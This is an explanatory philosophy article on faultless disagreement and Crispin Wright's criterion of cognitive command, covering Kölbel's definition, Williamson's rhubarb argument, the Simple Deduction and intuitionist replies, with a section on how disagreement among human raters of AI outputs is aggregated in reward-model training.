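# Cognitive command, faultless disagreement and predicates of personal taste

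## What it means to disagree without anyone being at fault

A faultless disagreement is one in which two people hold contradictory beliefs and neither has made a mistake. The phrase comes from the philosophy of language, where it became common in the early 2000s. The usual examples are matters of taste, such as food, jokes, paintings and faces. People constantly contradict each other about these things and rarely conclude that someone is mistaken. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases really are faultless disagreements. A related practical question has since come up for developers of AI systems, who must decide how to interpret disagreements among the people they pay to judge what the systems write.

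Crispin Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, contrasts two disagreements. In the first, two people who have shared an Italian dinner agree on a 12 percent tip but disagree about what it amounts to. At least one of them has the wrong figure, because of bad mental arithmetic, a mistyped key or a faulty phone. In the second, they disagree about whether sushi is delicious. One loves it, and the other cannot stand the smell of raw fish. Neither seems to have made a comparable error. Both have tasted sushi and mean what they say, and it is hard to see what going over the matter again would achieve.

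Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper given to the Aristotelian Society in 2003, compares a dispute over how many people are in a room with a dispute over whether sardines are tasty. Disagreement about the number of people is a reason to think that someone has miscounted, and to count again if the number matters. People don't treat disagreement about sardines as a reason to suspect a mistake or to check again.

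Grammar does not distinguish disputes of taste from disputes of fact. "Snails are delicious" looks just like "the snails eaten in France are not found in Scotland", as "cockroaches are disgusting" does "cockroaches feed only on decomposing matter". Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, lists pairs of this sort and speaks of "disputes of inclination" and "disputes of fact". Disputes of fact may also be very hard to settle. Two people might argue all their lives about whether there are living organisms elsewhere in the solar system, but neither would expect to reach a point where the right thing to say is that both are free of error and should agree to differ.

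### Propositions, disagreement and truth

In philosophy, a proposition is the thing a person believes. An English speaker who says "sushi is delicious" and a German speaker who says the same in German express one proposition, and each can believe it, doubt it or deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* describes propositions as what people believe, what sentences mean, and what is primarily true or false. It also reports David Lewis's suspicion that no single kind of thing can fill all these roles. The important point for disputes about taste is that the thing a person believes can itself be true or false.

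Cohnitz and Marques (2013) point out in *Disagreements* that "disagreement" can mean either an activity, in which two people argue, or a state, in which two people have incompatible beliefs. People can be in that state even if they have never met or one of them is long dead. They can also argue without having incompatible beliefs. William James described a camping party that quarrelled over whether a man who circles a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps the trunk between them. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. The campers accepted the same facts about the man and the squirrel, and their dispute was merely verbal. Disagreement in the sense that matters here requires one person to believe a proposition and the other to believe its negation. "I'm tired" and "well,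 I'm not" therefore don't express a disagreement, because each speaker can accept what the other has said.

Truth needs a little care too. There is a thin way of using the word "true" on which it adds next to nothing: to say that it is true that snow is white is just to say that snow is white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deflationists as the philosophers who think that nothing more of significance remains to be said about truth. One can accept the thin use without going that far. Wright accepts the schema

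"P" is true if and only if P

and agrees that the concept of truth contains little else, but holds that in some areas truth may turn out to be something more substantial, such as accurate representation of how things are.

Under the schema, "sushi is delicious" is true if and only if sushi is delicious. Anyone who thinks sushi is delicious can therefore call that opinion true without having discovered a hidden property of sushi. But they must also call the opposite opinion false. One of the central questions in the philosophical debate is whether someone who calls an opinion false is already accusing its holder of a mistake.

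### Two ways of being at fault

A person can be at fault in how they formed an opinion or in holding a false one. Wright calls the first kind "cognitive-procedural" fault, or procedural fault for short. It covers relying on bad evidence, misjudging good evidence, and trusting poor eyesight or an unreliable memory. The second kind is called alethic fault.

Mistakes in reasoning and false beliefs usually occur together. Suppose a diner wants to leave a 12 percent tip on an 85 dollar bill. Ten percent is 8.50 and two percent is 1.70, so the tip should be 10.20. A diner who absent-mindedly takes ten percent of 85 to be 8 has made a mistake in reasoning, and ends up with the false belief that the tip should be 9.70.

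A belief can also be true even though the procedure behind it was faulty. Suppose the same diner makes a second mistake and takes two percent to be 2.20. The errors cancel, so the total is now 10.20, which is correct. The diner believes the truth by luck, and the procedural fault is worse than before. Wright gives similar cases. Mr. Magoo, the very short-sighted cartoon character, believes that no traffic is coming, and he is right, but he cannot properly see the crossing. Someone believes that the kettle is whistling, and it is, but the sound they heard was a sudden attack of tinnitus.

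The opposite case is a careful person with a false belief. A juror may weigh all the testimony sensibly and still convict an innocent defendant because three witnesses lied skillfully. Wright thinks this can happen with most subjects but not with sums like the tip, where anyone who carries out a reliable method properly will get the right answer, so a wrong answer always involves a mistake in the working.

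Two equally careful jurors may vote differently because one gives a little more weight to an alibi. Neither deserves blame, but one of them believes something false and would be better off with the other's opinion. Their disagreement is nobody's fault in that sense, but a dispute over whether sushi is tasty seems faultless in a different sense. Someone who shrugs at a difference over sushi does not usually mean that one side has an excuse for being wrong.

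### Kölbel's definition and the ordinary view

As far as Wright has been able to find, the term "faultless disagreement" first appeared in print in Kölbel's paper. The definition there has two clauses. A faultless disagreement is a situation with a thinker A, a thinker B and a proposition p, such that

(a) A believes p, and B believes not-p;

(b) neither A nor B has made a mistake.

Clause (a) excludes the campers because they weren't disagreeing about a single proposition. Clause (b) also excludes the jurors, if "mistake" covers false belief as well as careless thinking. Wright explicitly requires that nobody in a faultless disagreement have either a procedural or an alethic fault.

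Kölbel gives the example of Olivia, who believes that Matisse was a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity, who believes that Picasso was better. Both know the two painters' work well and have thought about the question enough. Kölbel suggests that each may have exactly the opinion she ought to have, so that changing her mind would be a mistake. This is a much stronger claim than that neither woman is to blame. The definition does not mention taste, and Kölbel thinks that moral value, the justification of beliefs and probability are also candidates. Two football fans with the same evidence might disagree over whether Brazil will probably win the World Cup because they started from different estimates, and some theorists of probability would find nothing to correct in either. How far the list extends is controversial, but the intuition that neither side is at fault is strongest for taste.

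The definition applies to individual disputes, and Kölbel is careful not to claim that every dispute about taste is faultless. Suppose Bob thinks that Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling, another film actress of the period, and Paul disagrees. If both have seen the films and given the question some thought, perhaps neither is wrong. But if Bob has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, his opinion may rest only on a bad memory, and he might drop it after looking at a photograph or talking to Paul. In that case Bob has made an ordinary mistake about a matter of taste.

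To say that a subject allows faultless disagreement is to say that some disputes within it might be faultless, which leaves open whether a particular dispute is. Wright similarly allows that some disputes of inclination end once one party learns a missing fact or has an experience that the other has already had. Someone who has only eaten poor sushi, for example, may lack the relevant experience. But in these subjects, a dispute may well continue even when both parties are informed, experienced and attentive, because one of them values or enjoys something that the other does not. Wright's 1992 criterion of "cognitive command" was an early attempt to say which subjects rule this out.

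The proverb *de gustibus non est disputandum*, "there is no disputing about tastes", expresses the attitude behind all this. David Hume spelled it out in 1757, writing that a thousand different sentiments about one object may all be right because none of them represents anything in the object itself, though he went on to look for a standard of taste. Wright (2006) gives a more exact statement in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, using a disagreement with the philosopher Timothy Williamson over stewed rhubarb. Wright imagines that Williamson finds it delicious, while Wright himself finds its dry acidity highly disagreeable. On what Wright calls the Ordinary View, the two really contradict each other, neither need be mistaken or otherwise at fault, and each may rationally keep his opinion after discovering that the other will not change his.

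That last element separates taste from guesswork. Two people who cannot see into a sealed box may say "your guess is as good as mine" about its contents. They should hold their guesses loosely, since one may be wrong and neither person can tell which. Someone who says "your opinion is as good as mine" about rhubarb gives no such warning, and suggests instead that neither person can be wrong about whether it tastes good.

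Whether people in general think this way is a question of fact, but the philosophers who started the debate mostly relied on their own impressions. Kölbel says that most people believe in faultless disagreement. Nearly twenty years later, Wright calls this the "Folk View" but is more cautious. He still finds it entrenched in ordinary thought about food and comedy, but he does not claim that it is universal or even predominant, and he cites psychological studies in which many people treat moral questions, and sometimes questions of taste, as having right answers. A popular view can also be incoherent, and a short proof appears to show that two people who genuinely contradict each other cannot both be free of mistake.

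### Raters of AI outputs

Companies that build language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, employ people called raters or annotators to judge what the models write. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a rater typically sees two answers to the same request and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some projects instead have raters score single answers, say from 1 to 5. When several raters judge the same item, developers often merge their verdicts, commonly by majority vote. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, calls the result the gold label, the single label that everyone who later uses the data treats as correct. Some developers write gold labels themselves and use them to check the raters, as Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Developers then use the raters'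 judgments to train a reward model, a second program that scores any answer by predicting how well people will like it. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

Whether a split between raters is a mistake matters when their answers are merged. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard procedure assumes that combining raters' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. That is reasonable for a question like Plank's "does this image contain a bird?" A rater who says no to a photograph of a sparrow has probably clicked the wrong button, and a vote is an easy way to remove the error. The assumption fits Lambert's example less well. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites the reader to say which poem is better. If five raters split three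 to two because they like different kinds of verse, the vote discards two raters' preferences without correcting a mistake.

The loss carries over into the reward model. In a widely used method, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe, the model gives the answers scores r_A and r_B, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

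If three raters in five prefer A, the gap between the scores that best fits their answers is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, a mild preference. After a majority vote, the data show only that A won, as they would if all five had agreed, and training on that example widens the gap. A language model that learns from such scores will tend to write to the majority's taste.

Keeping every verdict does not fully solve the problem, because some verdicts are mistakes, and developers cannot tell which ones from the topic of the question. Lambert also discusses a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Two raters who disagree about the answers to that request may simply like different poems. But one of them may not have noticed that the poem they prefer breaks the rule. That would be the same sort of mistake as Bob's, and a second look would correct it.

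## Wright's cognitive command, 1992 to 1996

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright asked in which subjects a dispute must involve a mistake, even if no one ever finds it. The book is part of a long debate over realism, roughly the view that statements in some area describe things that are as they are whatever anyone thinks of them. Most people are realists about chemistry, but few are realists about jokes. Wright rejected the view that the two differ because only statements about chemistry can be true or false, and he looked for the difference elsewhere.

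### Minimal truth-aptness

Philosophers who doubted the objectivity of morals used to deny that moral statements are true. *Truth in Ethics* (Wright 1995) describes two forms of this denial. J. L. Mackie held that moral statements are meant to be true but are systematically false, because the world contains no moral properties for them to describe. A. J. Ayer, R. M. Hare and later Simon Blackburn held that "stealing is wrong" only looks like a statement and in fact expresses an attitude, a view called expressivism.

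Wright thinks that anyone who accepts Mackie's view and keeps making moral judgments is relying on opinions they rank with superstition. Mackie's defenders might answer that some moral opinions are still better than others by a lesser standard than truth. Wright then asks why moral truth should not consist in meeting that standard.

Wright's case against expressivism uses this argument: stealing is wrong; if stealing is wrong, conniving at stealing is wrong; therefore conniving at stealing is wrong. Anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion is irrational. But on an account that Blackburn once proposed, the "if" sentence expresses approval of disapproving of conniving at stealing if one disapproves of stealing. Someone who has that approval and disapproves of stealing, but doesn't disapprove of conniving at it, has only failed to live up to their own values, which is a much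 milder lapse than refusing a valid inference. Wright grants that expressivists have other proposals, but he doesn't want doubts about moral objectivity to depend on whether one of them works.

So Wright makes it easy for a sentence to count as true or false. The sentences of an area are minimally truth-apt if people can negate them, put them after "if" and report others as believing them, and if speakers acknowledge standards for when it is proper to assert them. "That joke is funny" meets both conditions. "If that joke is funny, why is nobody laughing?" makes sense, and a person who calls a joke funny without having heard it violates the standards for asserting it. Barton points out in *Warrant and Objectivity* that "Good morning" cannot be true or false.

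Wright argues that for any area that passes, one can define a predicate that obeys a short list of platitudes about truth. Besides the schema for "true", the list includes the platitudes that to assert something is to present it as true, that anything that can be true has a negation that can be true, that a true statement corresponds to the facts, and that a statement can be justified without being true, or true without being justified. On this view, obeying these platitudes is enough for a word to mean "true".

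Comedy and physics are both truth-apt, so truth-aptness cannot be what separates them. To explain how they could still differ, Wright (1998) briefly compares truth with identity in *Comrades against Quietism*. The word "same" has one meaning, but what makes things the same varies. A table today is the same table as yesterday's because it has continued through space and time, while two lines have the same direction because they are parallel. Truth might likewise be one concept, even if what makes a statement true differs between physics and comedy.

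The question about an area is then what further features truth has there. Cognitive command is one such feature. The others in the book concern whether truths can lie beyond all possible evidence, whether the best opinion reflects the facts or settles them (the "Euthyphro contrast", after Plato's dialogue), and how much the facts explain besides people's beliefs about them (their "width of cosmological role").

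### The definition

On the thin reading, every true statement corresponds to the facts, including "that joke is funny". Wright wants a test for when correspondence is more than this, as when a photograph corresponds to a scene. He starts from the idea that if two devices whose function is to represent work properly in suitable conditions, their outputs will differ if and only if their inputs differ. Barton illustrates this with sculpture students who each copy the same piece with a pantograph, a mechanical copying tool. If the copies differ, a student may have handled the tool badly, or one of its wires may have stretched. If nothing like that happened, the original must have changed between copies, as soft clay might on a warm day.

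Now put people in place of the devices and beliefs in place of the copies. Suppose that beliefs about a subject really do represent it, and that two people hold contradictory ones. Then something must have gone wrong on the way to one belief or the other. An early statement of the criterion in *Truth and Objectivity* lists what this could be:

- Divergent input: the two are working from different information, so that at least one of them is ignorant of something or misinformed.
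- Unsuitable conditions: someone was distracted or inattentive, and so reasoned badly or overlooked something.
- Malfunction: someone weighed the data with prejudice, giving it too much or too little weight, or held to a dogma.

All of these are procedural faults. The full definition comes later in the book, and Ferrari (2014), in *Disagreement and the Normativity of Truth beneath Cognitive Command*, examines it clause by clause. An area of discourse exerts cognitive command if and only if it is a priori that any difference of opinion within it will involve "something which may properly be regarded as a cognitive shortcoming", unless the difference is excusable as a result of

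(a) vagueness in the disputed statement,

(b) vagueness in the standards for accepting it, or

(c) variation in how much evidence different people personally require.

The exemptions are needed because even plainly factual subjects have borderline cases. Two people with good eyesight may disagree about whether a patch of color is red or orange. If the patch is on the border between the two, neither has necessarily made a mistake, and nobody would conclude that its color is a matter of taste.

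Terence Horgan objected that scientists often agree about what the relevant evidence is but disagree about what it supports on balance, because their evidence thresholds differ. Wright (1996) replies in *Response to Commentators* that exemption (c) already covers this. The reply is fair, but such a broad exemption makes it hard to show that any area lacks cognitive command. Barton argues that jury verdicts lack it, since attentive, unprejudiced jurors who understand the law may still disagree. But Barton is working from the early version of the definition, which has no exemptions. Under the full definition, such disagreement does little to show that verdicts lack cognitive command, because exemption (c) covers jurors who want different amounts of evidence before they convict.

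### Why a priori, and why a whole area

Without the requirement that the claim be a priori, the criterion would measure the wrong thing. Ferrari asks what would follow if biology had given all human beings the same palate. Anyone who dissented about rhubarb would then in fact have something like a defect, but this would be a discovery about human bodies. We could still coherently imagine healthy eaters with other palates who disagreed, so the discovery would not show that "rhubarb is delicious" represents anything. In contrast, nobody needs physiology to know that if two people get different totals from one column of figures, at least one has made a mistake.

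Timothy Williamson objects that the a priori requirement sets the standard impossibly high. He argues that no one in the Stone Age could have refuted, by reflection alone, the speculation that color is as basic a property of things as shape, and that science has to find out whether a human response detects a real feature of the world. Wright replies that if science is to tell us which qualities are real, we must already regard science as objective, and he asks how anyone could have established that except a priori. He admits that a proper answer would take much longer. Ferrari suggests that little is lost by requiring only that the link between disagreement and shortcoming come from the content of the statements, without demanding that anyone be able to know it a priori. The imaginary shared palate still fails that test, because it is a fact about eaters and not about the content of their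 statements.

The criterion applies to areas of discourse because a single dispute cannot show which kind of subject it belongs to. A dispute over a joke may involve a shortcoming, since one person may have missed the pun, but humour meets the criterion only if disputes about jokes have to involve one. Barton complains that *Truth and Objectivity* never explains how to tell one area from another, and suggests going by distinctive vocabulary, such as "funny" or "delicious". That works for pure cases, but less well for a verdict on the goldfish poems, which depends on both checking a rule and liking verse.

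### Applying the criterion

Elementary arithmetic exerts cognitive command if anything does. Wright cannot understand how a disagreement over a simple calculation could continue unless a cognitive shortcoming were part of the explanation. This does not show that sums describe a realm of numbers. As Ferrari notes, a person can accept that someone has made a mistake in every such case and still doubt that arithmetic represents anything. Cognitive command is necessary for full realism, but Wright never claimed that it was sufficient.

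Counting the people in a room works in nearly the same way. Barton imagines two fluent speakers answering questions about a stable scene that both can see clearly. If one says there are eleven people and the other says twelve, someone has missed a person, misheard the question or misused a word, and we can know this without knowing anything about the observers. The one complication is that "in the room" is vague, so if a guest is standing in the doorway, the different totals may be excusable under exemption (a).

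Comedy is Wright's standard example of an area without cognitive command. Two people can watch the same sketch attentively, understand every word, and disagree about whether it was funny. The concept of being funny doesn't require us to suppose that one of them made a mistake. Nor can one of them have missed a fact hidden from everybody, because according to Wright it makes no sense to think of a situation as definitely funny if humans can't, even in principle, recognize that it is. Likewise, some disputes about the taste of food rest on a mistake, but they need not.

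Theoretical physics ought to satisfy cognitive command, as arithmetic does, but it is a difficult case for the criterion. In *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, Wright (1994) recalls an example from the book in which two scientific theorists follow good method without lapse and arrive at conflicting theories. If there is a fact of the matter, at least one of them is misrepresenting it, yet neither was careless, biased or badly informed by any standard they could have met. To keep physics within cognitive command, Wright has to say that merely holding an untrue opinion is, in such a case, a cognitive shortcoming. This adds an alethic fault to a list that had contained only procedural ones.

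Blackburn doubted that the test could be neutral. He argued that to decide whether a moral disagreement reveals a cognitive defect, one has to ask whether it is better seen as a failure of imagination or sympathy, or as a difference of policy, and that these are the considerations that lead to expressivism. Wright thinks he can allow for them, because a person who asserts something may also be doing other things, such as expressing sympathy or urging a policy, and the sentence can still be truth-apt.

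### What counts as cognitive

Wright anticipated a "trivialising theorist" who accepts the definition of cognitive command but regards the sense of humor as a cognitive faculty like any other, so that anyone who fails to laugh at a funny joke has a cognitive shortcoming. Every truth-apt area would then exert cognitive command, and the contrast between comedy and physics would disappear. One could respond by defining "cognitive faculty" independently, but Wright thinks this is dauntingly hard and doubts that anyone could do it without first deciding which opinions are factual.

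He instead puts the burden on the opponent. Suppose two people disagree only about whether a joke is funny. Neither reasoned their way to an opinion, and everyone agrees that the answer is not beyond reach. Anyone who insists that one of them has a cognitive shortcoming must assume that people have a special faculty that responds directly to funniness. They must also explain how the faculty works and how it is attuned to funniness. That account must be part of the best explanation of what people actually do, including why people who have not consulted one another often find the same things funny.

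Mark Sainsbury thought this requirement was too strong. In his lean sense, a faculty is just an inner state that systematically disposes someone to respond in a certain way to a certain range of inputs. Some people can sort chicks into male and female without being able to say how, and some tasters can name the region a wine comes from. We call these abilities cognitive without knowing how they work, so he saw no reason to require more of the sense of humor.

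Wright answers that we believe the hunches of chicken-sexers and wine tasters track something because they prove correct when checked against other evidence of a chick's sex or a wine's origin. To treat the sense of humor in the same way, we would need another means of detecting that a joke is funny, against which to check people's laughter. If that means were itself an unexplained knack, it would need checking in turn, so eventually we would have to explain how some method of detection works.

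For comedy this seems right. When we doubt someone's sense of humor, we can compare it only with what amuses other people, and the reliability of amusement is itself in question. But Wright has shown only that nobody has yet justified calling the sense of humor cognitive. Whether anyone could do so seems partly a question for psychology, which fits poorly with his insistence that the status of an area is open to a priori reflection. Williamson's complaint about the a priori is harder to set aside here than it was for color.

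### Williamson's rhubarb argument

Williamson also had an argument that needs no theory of faculties. If one person believes that rhubarb is disgusting, another believes that it is delicious, and both opinions are true, then by the schema for "true" rhubarb is both disgusting and delicious, which is impossible. We therefore know a priori that the opinions are not both true, and it seems to follow that any such difference of opinion involves something that deserves to be called a cognitive shortcoming. Because the argument uses only minimal truth, it would apply to every truth-apt area.

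Wright's first reply is that Williamson needs more than "not both are true". Someone has a shortcoming only if one opinion or the other is untrue. The step from "not both A and B" to "either not A or not B" is valid in classical logic, but it relies on there being a definite answer about which opinion fails. Wright says this assumption may beg the question in a debate over whether there is any fact of the matter about taste.

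He then builds a stronger version on Williamson's behalf that avoids the disputed step. Ann believes that rhubarb is disgusting, Ben believes that it is not, and we suppose that neither has a shortcoming. If rhubarb were disgusting, Ben would be wrong, contrary to the supposition. So rhubarb is not disgusting. But then Ann is wrong, which also contradicts the supposition, so the supposition is false.

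Wright accepts this conclusion and denies that it gives taste cognitive command. Let S be the claim that the dispute between Ann and Ben involves a cognitive shortcoming. Ann and Ben's case proves

not-not-S,

while cognitive command requires it to be a priori that

S.

Classical logic allows the step from the first to the second, but Wright rejects that step. *Truth and Objectivity* had already argued that classical logic fails in any area where a statement can be true only if evidence for it is available, and where there is no guarantee that evidence will decide every question.

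Wright compares taste with vagueness to show that the refusal is reasonable. He holds that for some shades between red and purple, it is permissible to say "purple" and permissible to say something else. The argument about Ann and Ben applies unchanged to two people who disagree over such a shade, and it would be absurd to conclude that one of them must be in error. Wright thinks we should instead conclude that each may permissibly regard the other as mistaken, since that follows from an opinion each may hold. Cognitive command also requires the charge of error to be mandatory, and known a priori to be so.

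The comparison will persuade only people who already share Wright's view of vagueness, and Williamson does not. He thinks there is an exact point at which red gives way to purple, although nobody can know where it is. In correspondence he told Wright that disputes over borderline shades involve a shortcoming, at least if it is a shortcoming to believe what one does not know. Wright sees little reason to count that as a shortcoming. Still, anyone who keeps classical logic and counts an untrue opinion as a shortcoming must accept Williamson's conclusion.

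Even if the reply succeeds, it limits what Wright can claim. If not-not-S is proved, nobody may assert not-S, the claim that the dispute involves no shortcoming. Wright says so, and admits that the book was not always careful enough on the point. We may say that a dispute about rhubarb need not involve a shortcoming, in the sense that no a priori consideration requires one, but not that it involves none. The failure of cognitive command is therefore weaker than faultless disagreement as Kölbel later defined it, because the second clause of his definition is that neither person has made a mistake.

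Wright's other reply is about what counts as a "shortcoming". In physics, where the truth may be undetectable, holding an untrue opinion is enough. No one thinks the truth about rhubarb is undetectable, so if Ann's opinion is untrue, there must be a flaw in how she formed it, and learning of that flaw would give someone with no views on rhubarb a reason to distrust her. Williamson would have to show that one party to every such dispute has a flaw of this kind, and Wright does not believe that a few lines of logic can show that. Stewart Shapiro and William Taschek argued in 1996 that a short logical argument can show it.

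Another way to save the criterion would be to return to the early list and count only procedural faults. Williamson's argument would then not apply, because it concerns false opinions, not careless ones. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends a position of this sort, calls it divergentism, and attributes it to the earlier Wright. On this view, two people with all the relevant information and the same standards can disagree about one proposition without either being at epistemic fault, although only one of them is right. The drawback is that, because the two physicists are blameless, physics would then lack cognitive command, though it was supposed to be a clear case of it. One party to every dispute over rhubarb would also still be wrong. Wright later gave the position up and, as Price reports, amended the view of *Truth and Objectivity*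 to allow faultless disagreement in areas that are only minimally truth-apt.

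## The proof that someone must be mistaken, 1996 to 2006

In 2006 Wright set out a stronger version of Williamson's argument about rhubarb. He calls it the Simple Deduction, and it takes eight lines. Let P be the proposition that rhubarb is disgusting.

1. Ann accepts P. (Assumption.)
2. Ben accepts not-P. (Assumption.)
3. Their disagreement involves no mistake. (Assumption.)
4. P. (Supposition, to see what follows.)
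5. Ben is making a mistake. (From 2 and 4.)
6. Not-P. (Line 5 contradicts line 3, so the supposition must go.)
7. Ann is making a mistake. (From 1 and 6.)
8. Line 3 is false. (Line 7 contradicts it.)

Anyone who accepts that Ann and Ben contradict each other must therefore deny that their disagreement is free of mistakes. The same argument applies to disagreements about things other than rhubarb.

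The argument makes few assumptions. P must be minimally truth-apt, and negation must behave as usual, so that if a supposition leads to a contradiction, its negation holds. Lines 5 and 7 also need a principle that Kölbel states separately, that it is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true. He means only that if a proposition is untrue, that is a reason not to believe it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

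The Simple Deduction does not rely on bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. It never assumes that rhubarb must either be disgusting or not. Kölbel also gives a more direct variant, which does need an assumption of this kind. If P, then Ben believes something untrue, and if not-P, then Ann does, so either Ann or Ben has made a mistake. This follows only given the law of excluded middle, that for any P, either P or not-P. The variant also has a stronger conclusion, that one of the two is mistaken, while the Simple Deduction establishes only that it is not the case that neither is. These conclusions are equivalent in classical logic, but Wright's reply depends on denying that they are.

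### Could there be no fact of the matter?

A natural objection is that rhubarb is neither disgusting nor not disgusting, because there is no fact of the matter. On this view, line 6 is too strong. When supposing P leads to a contradiction, we learn only that P is not true, and perhaps not-P isn't true either.

Wright discussed this response in 2001, crediting it to Patrick Greenough, and thought it achieved little. It requires us to separate P from the claim that P is true, though believing something is the same as believing that it is true. And even if we go no further than "P is not true", Ann accepts P, so she believes something that isn't true, and Ben does the same with not-P. They are then equals only because both are wrong. Sainsbury suggested to Wright that this may be the right verdict on borderline cases, where perhaps everyone should withhold judgment. It is a strange verdict in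 the rhubarb case, since few people would tell Ann that she should have no opinion about a food she has eaten and cannot stand.

### Shapiro and Taschek's version

Defenders of cognitive command could still count only procedural faults as shortcomings. The Simple Deduction would then be no threat, because it establishes nothing about how Ann and Ben formed their opinions.

Shapiro and Taschek blocked this way out in 1996 using epistemic constraint, the principle that if something is true, it is feasible to know it. "Feasible" means that some procedure available to humans would reveal the truth, given how the world actually is. The principle is doubtful for the distant past, but Wright finds it as natural for taste as for comedy. He thinks people already rely on it when they say there is no fact of the matter about taste, because they reason that if there were one, Ann and Ben could find it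 out, and they evidently can't.

Wright's new argument begins by supposing that neither Ann nor Ben has a cognitive shortcoming. Now suppose P. By epistemic constraint, it is feasible to know P, so Ben believes the opposite of something he could have known. That is a shortcoming, which contradicts the first supposition, so not-P. But then it is feasible to know not-P, and Ann believes the opposite of something she could have known. So it is false that neither has a shortcoming.

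The careful juror deceived by three lying witnesses is not a counterexample, because the juror was misinformed, and Wright's early list of shortcomings includes being misinformed. But nothing similar need be true of Ann or Ben, who have eaten the same dish and know the same things about it. The argument implies that there is a shortcoming somewhere, but does not indicate what it could be.

If the argument works, every area whose truths are all knowable exerts cognitive command. Wright held that areas with unknowable truths exert it anyway, so every area where statements can be true or false would exert it, and cognitive command could no longer distinguish physics from comedy.

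### Piazza's argument from meaning

Piazza (2005), in *Trivializing Cognitive Command*, reaches the same result with a different argument. For areas such as comedy, Wright had suggested that truth might be no more than "superassertibility". A statement is superassertible if people can have a warrant for asserting it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information. On this approach, understanding a statement means knowing when it is proper to assert it. Everyone who understands "disgusting" therefore knows the same standards for asserting "rhubarb is disgusting". If Ann and Ben have the same evidence but disagree about whether rhubarb is disgusting, at least one of them has misread the evidence or doesn't understand the word.

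One might answer that the standard refers to the speaker, who should call a food disgusting if it disgusts them. Two people could then follow the same rule and reach opposite verdicts. Piazza replies that such a rule cannot give "disgusting" a shared meaning, so Ann and Ben would not be disagreeing. Wright had proposed a less private rule for comedy, under which a person who calls a joke funny expects others with a similar sense of humor to be amused, and withdraws the claim if they aren't. Piazza objects that if other people's reactions can defeat the claim, then one party to a dispute has overlooked a reason to withdraw their claim.

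Piazza's claim about private standards is open to question, because people can share a meaning by agreeing on what follows from a statement, not only by agreeing on when to assert it. In Wright's example, Williamson thinks rhubarb delicious, orders the crumble and gives the plant a good place in his vegetable garden. Wright does neither, but both agree that someone who thinks rhubarb delicious would behave this way. Nobody can act on both opinions at once. By contrast, if a surgeon rejects a scalpel as blunt and an assistant warns an orderly that it is dangerously sharp, each can accept what the other says and act on it, so they do not disagree. Wright does not develop this into a full theory of meaning, but the examples give some reason to think that a rule tied to one's own reactions can leave room for real disagreement.

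### Quandaries and the blocked inference

In 2001 Wright accepted both the Simple Deduction and Shapiro and Taschek's argument up to their last lines, but objected to what people inferred from them. His model was intuitionism, the view that a mathematical statement cannot be true without a proof.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. When Wright was writing, nobody had proved or refuted it, and nobody could guarantee that a proof or refutation existed. If mathematical truth requires proof, then asserting that the conjecture is either true or false implies that a proof or refutation can be found. Intuitionists do not claim this, so they do not assert the law of excluded middle.

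Intuitionists don't deny excluded middle either, because its denial is contradictory. Suppose that "P or not-P" fails. If P held, "P or not-P" would hold, so P doesn't hold. But that is not-P, so "P or not-P" holds after all. This proof refutes the denial of excluded middle for every P, including Goldbach's conjecture, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the conjecture is true. To intuitionists, refuting the denial of a claim may therefore not be enough to establish the claim. Wright draws from this the general rule that in areas where truth is always knowable, a person knows an "either–or" statement only if they have some assurance that evidence for one side or the other can be found.

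He calls the questions that make this rule matter "quandaries". A question is a quandary for a person who

- does not know the answer;
- does not know any way of finding out;
- does not know that there is any way of finding out;
- does not know that it is even possible to know the answer.

The person must also not know that an answer is impossible. Epistemic constraint, the principle that truths are knowable, requires this. If we knew that nobody could know P, we could infer that P is not true. If we also knew that nobody could know not-P, we could infer that not-P is not true, which contradicts the first conclusion. Wright counts three kinds of question as quandaries: unsolved mathematical problems, borderline cases of words like "red", and disputes about taste as they appear to an onlooker.

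Let A be "Ann is mistaken" and B be "Ben is mistaken". The inference that Wright blocks runs from

not (not-A and not-B)

to

A or B.

The Simple Deduction proves the upper line, and an intuitionist accepts it. The lower line follows in classical logic, but under epistemic constraint it would mean that somebody could locate the mistake, and the deduction gives no reason to think so. An intuitionist can therefore agree that Ann and Ben are not both free of error without accepting the claim cognitive command requires, that one of them is in error.

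This reply also applies to Piazza's own argument. He claims that it does not, because his argument refutes a plain conjunction, "Ann is innocent and Ben is innocent", with no negations inside it. But refuting the conjunction shows only that they are not both innocent, and inferring "either Ann is not innocent or Ben is not" from this is also invalid in intuitionistic logic.

In 2006 Wright added a simpler reason to withhold bivalence, which may appeal to readers who doubt epistemic constraint. If every statement about what is delicious had to be true or false, "delicious" would have to stand for a property that rhubarb definitely has or definitely lacks. Normal speakers could be completely wrong about this property in an everyday case. Nobody has said what the property might be, or how the word came to stand for it. Wright thinks that a disagreement about a dessert should not commit anyone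 to such a property.

### Four demands

It is one thing to keep cognitive command from becoming trivial and another to vindicate the ordinary attitude to taste. In 2006 Wright measured his reply against the three elements of the Ordinary View, and Wright later sharpened these and added one more. An account of disputes like Ann and Ben's should satisfy four demands:

- Genuine disagreement: if Ann is rational, she will treat any reason to think Ben right as a reason to think herself mistaken, and likewise for Ben.
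- Faultlessness: neither of them need have any procedural or alethic fault.
- Sustainability: neither need become less confident merely on discovering the disagreement.
- Parity: Ann and Ben themselves, and not only onlookers, can recognize that the dispute is faultless.

Wright's reply meets the demand for genuine disagreement, since Ann and Ben contradict each other over one proposition and cannot both be right.

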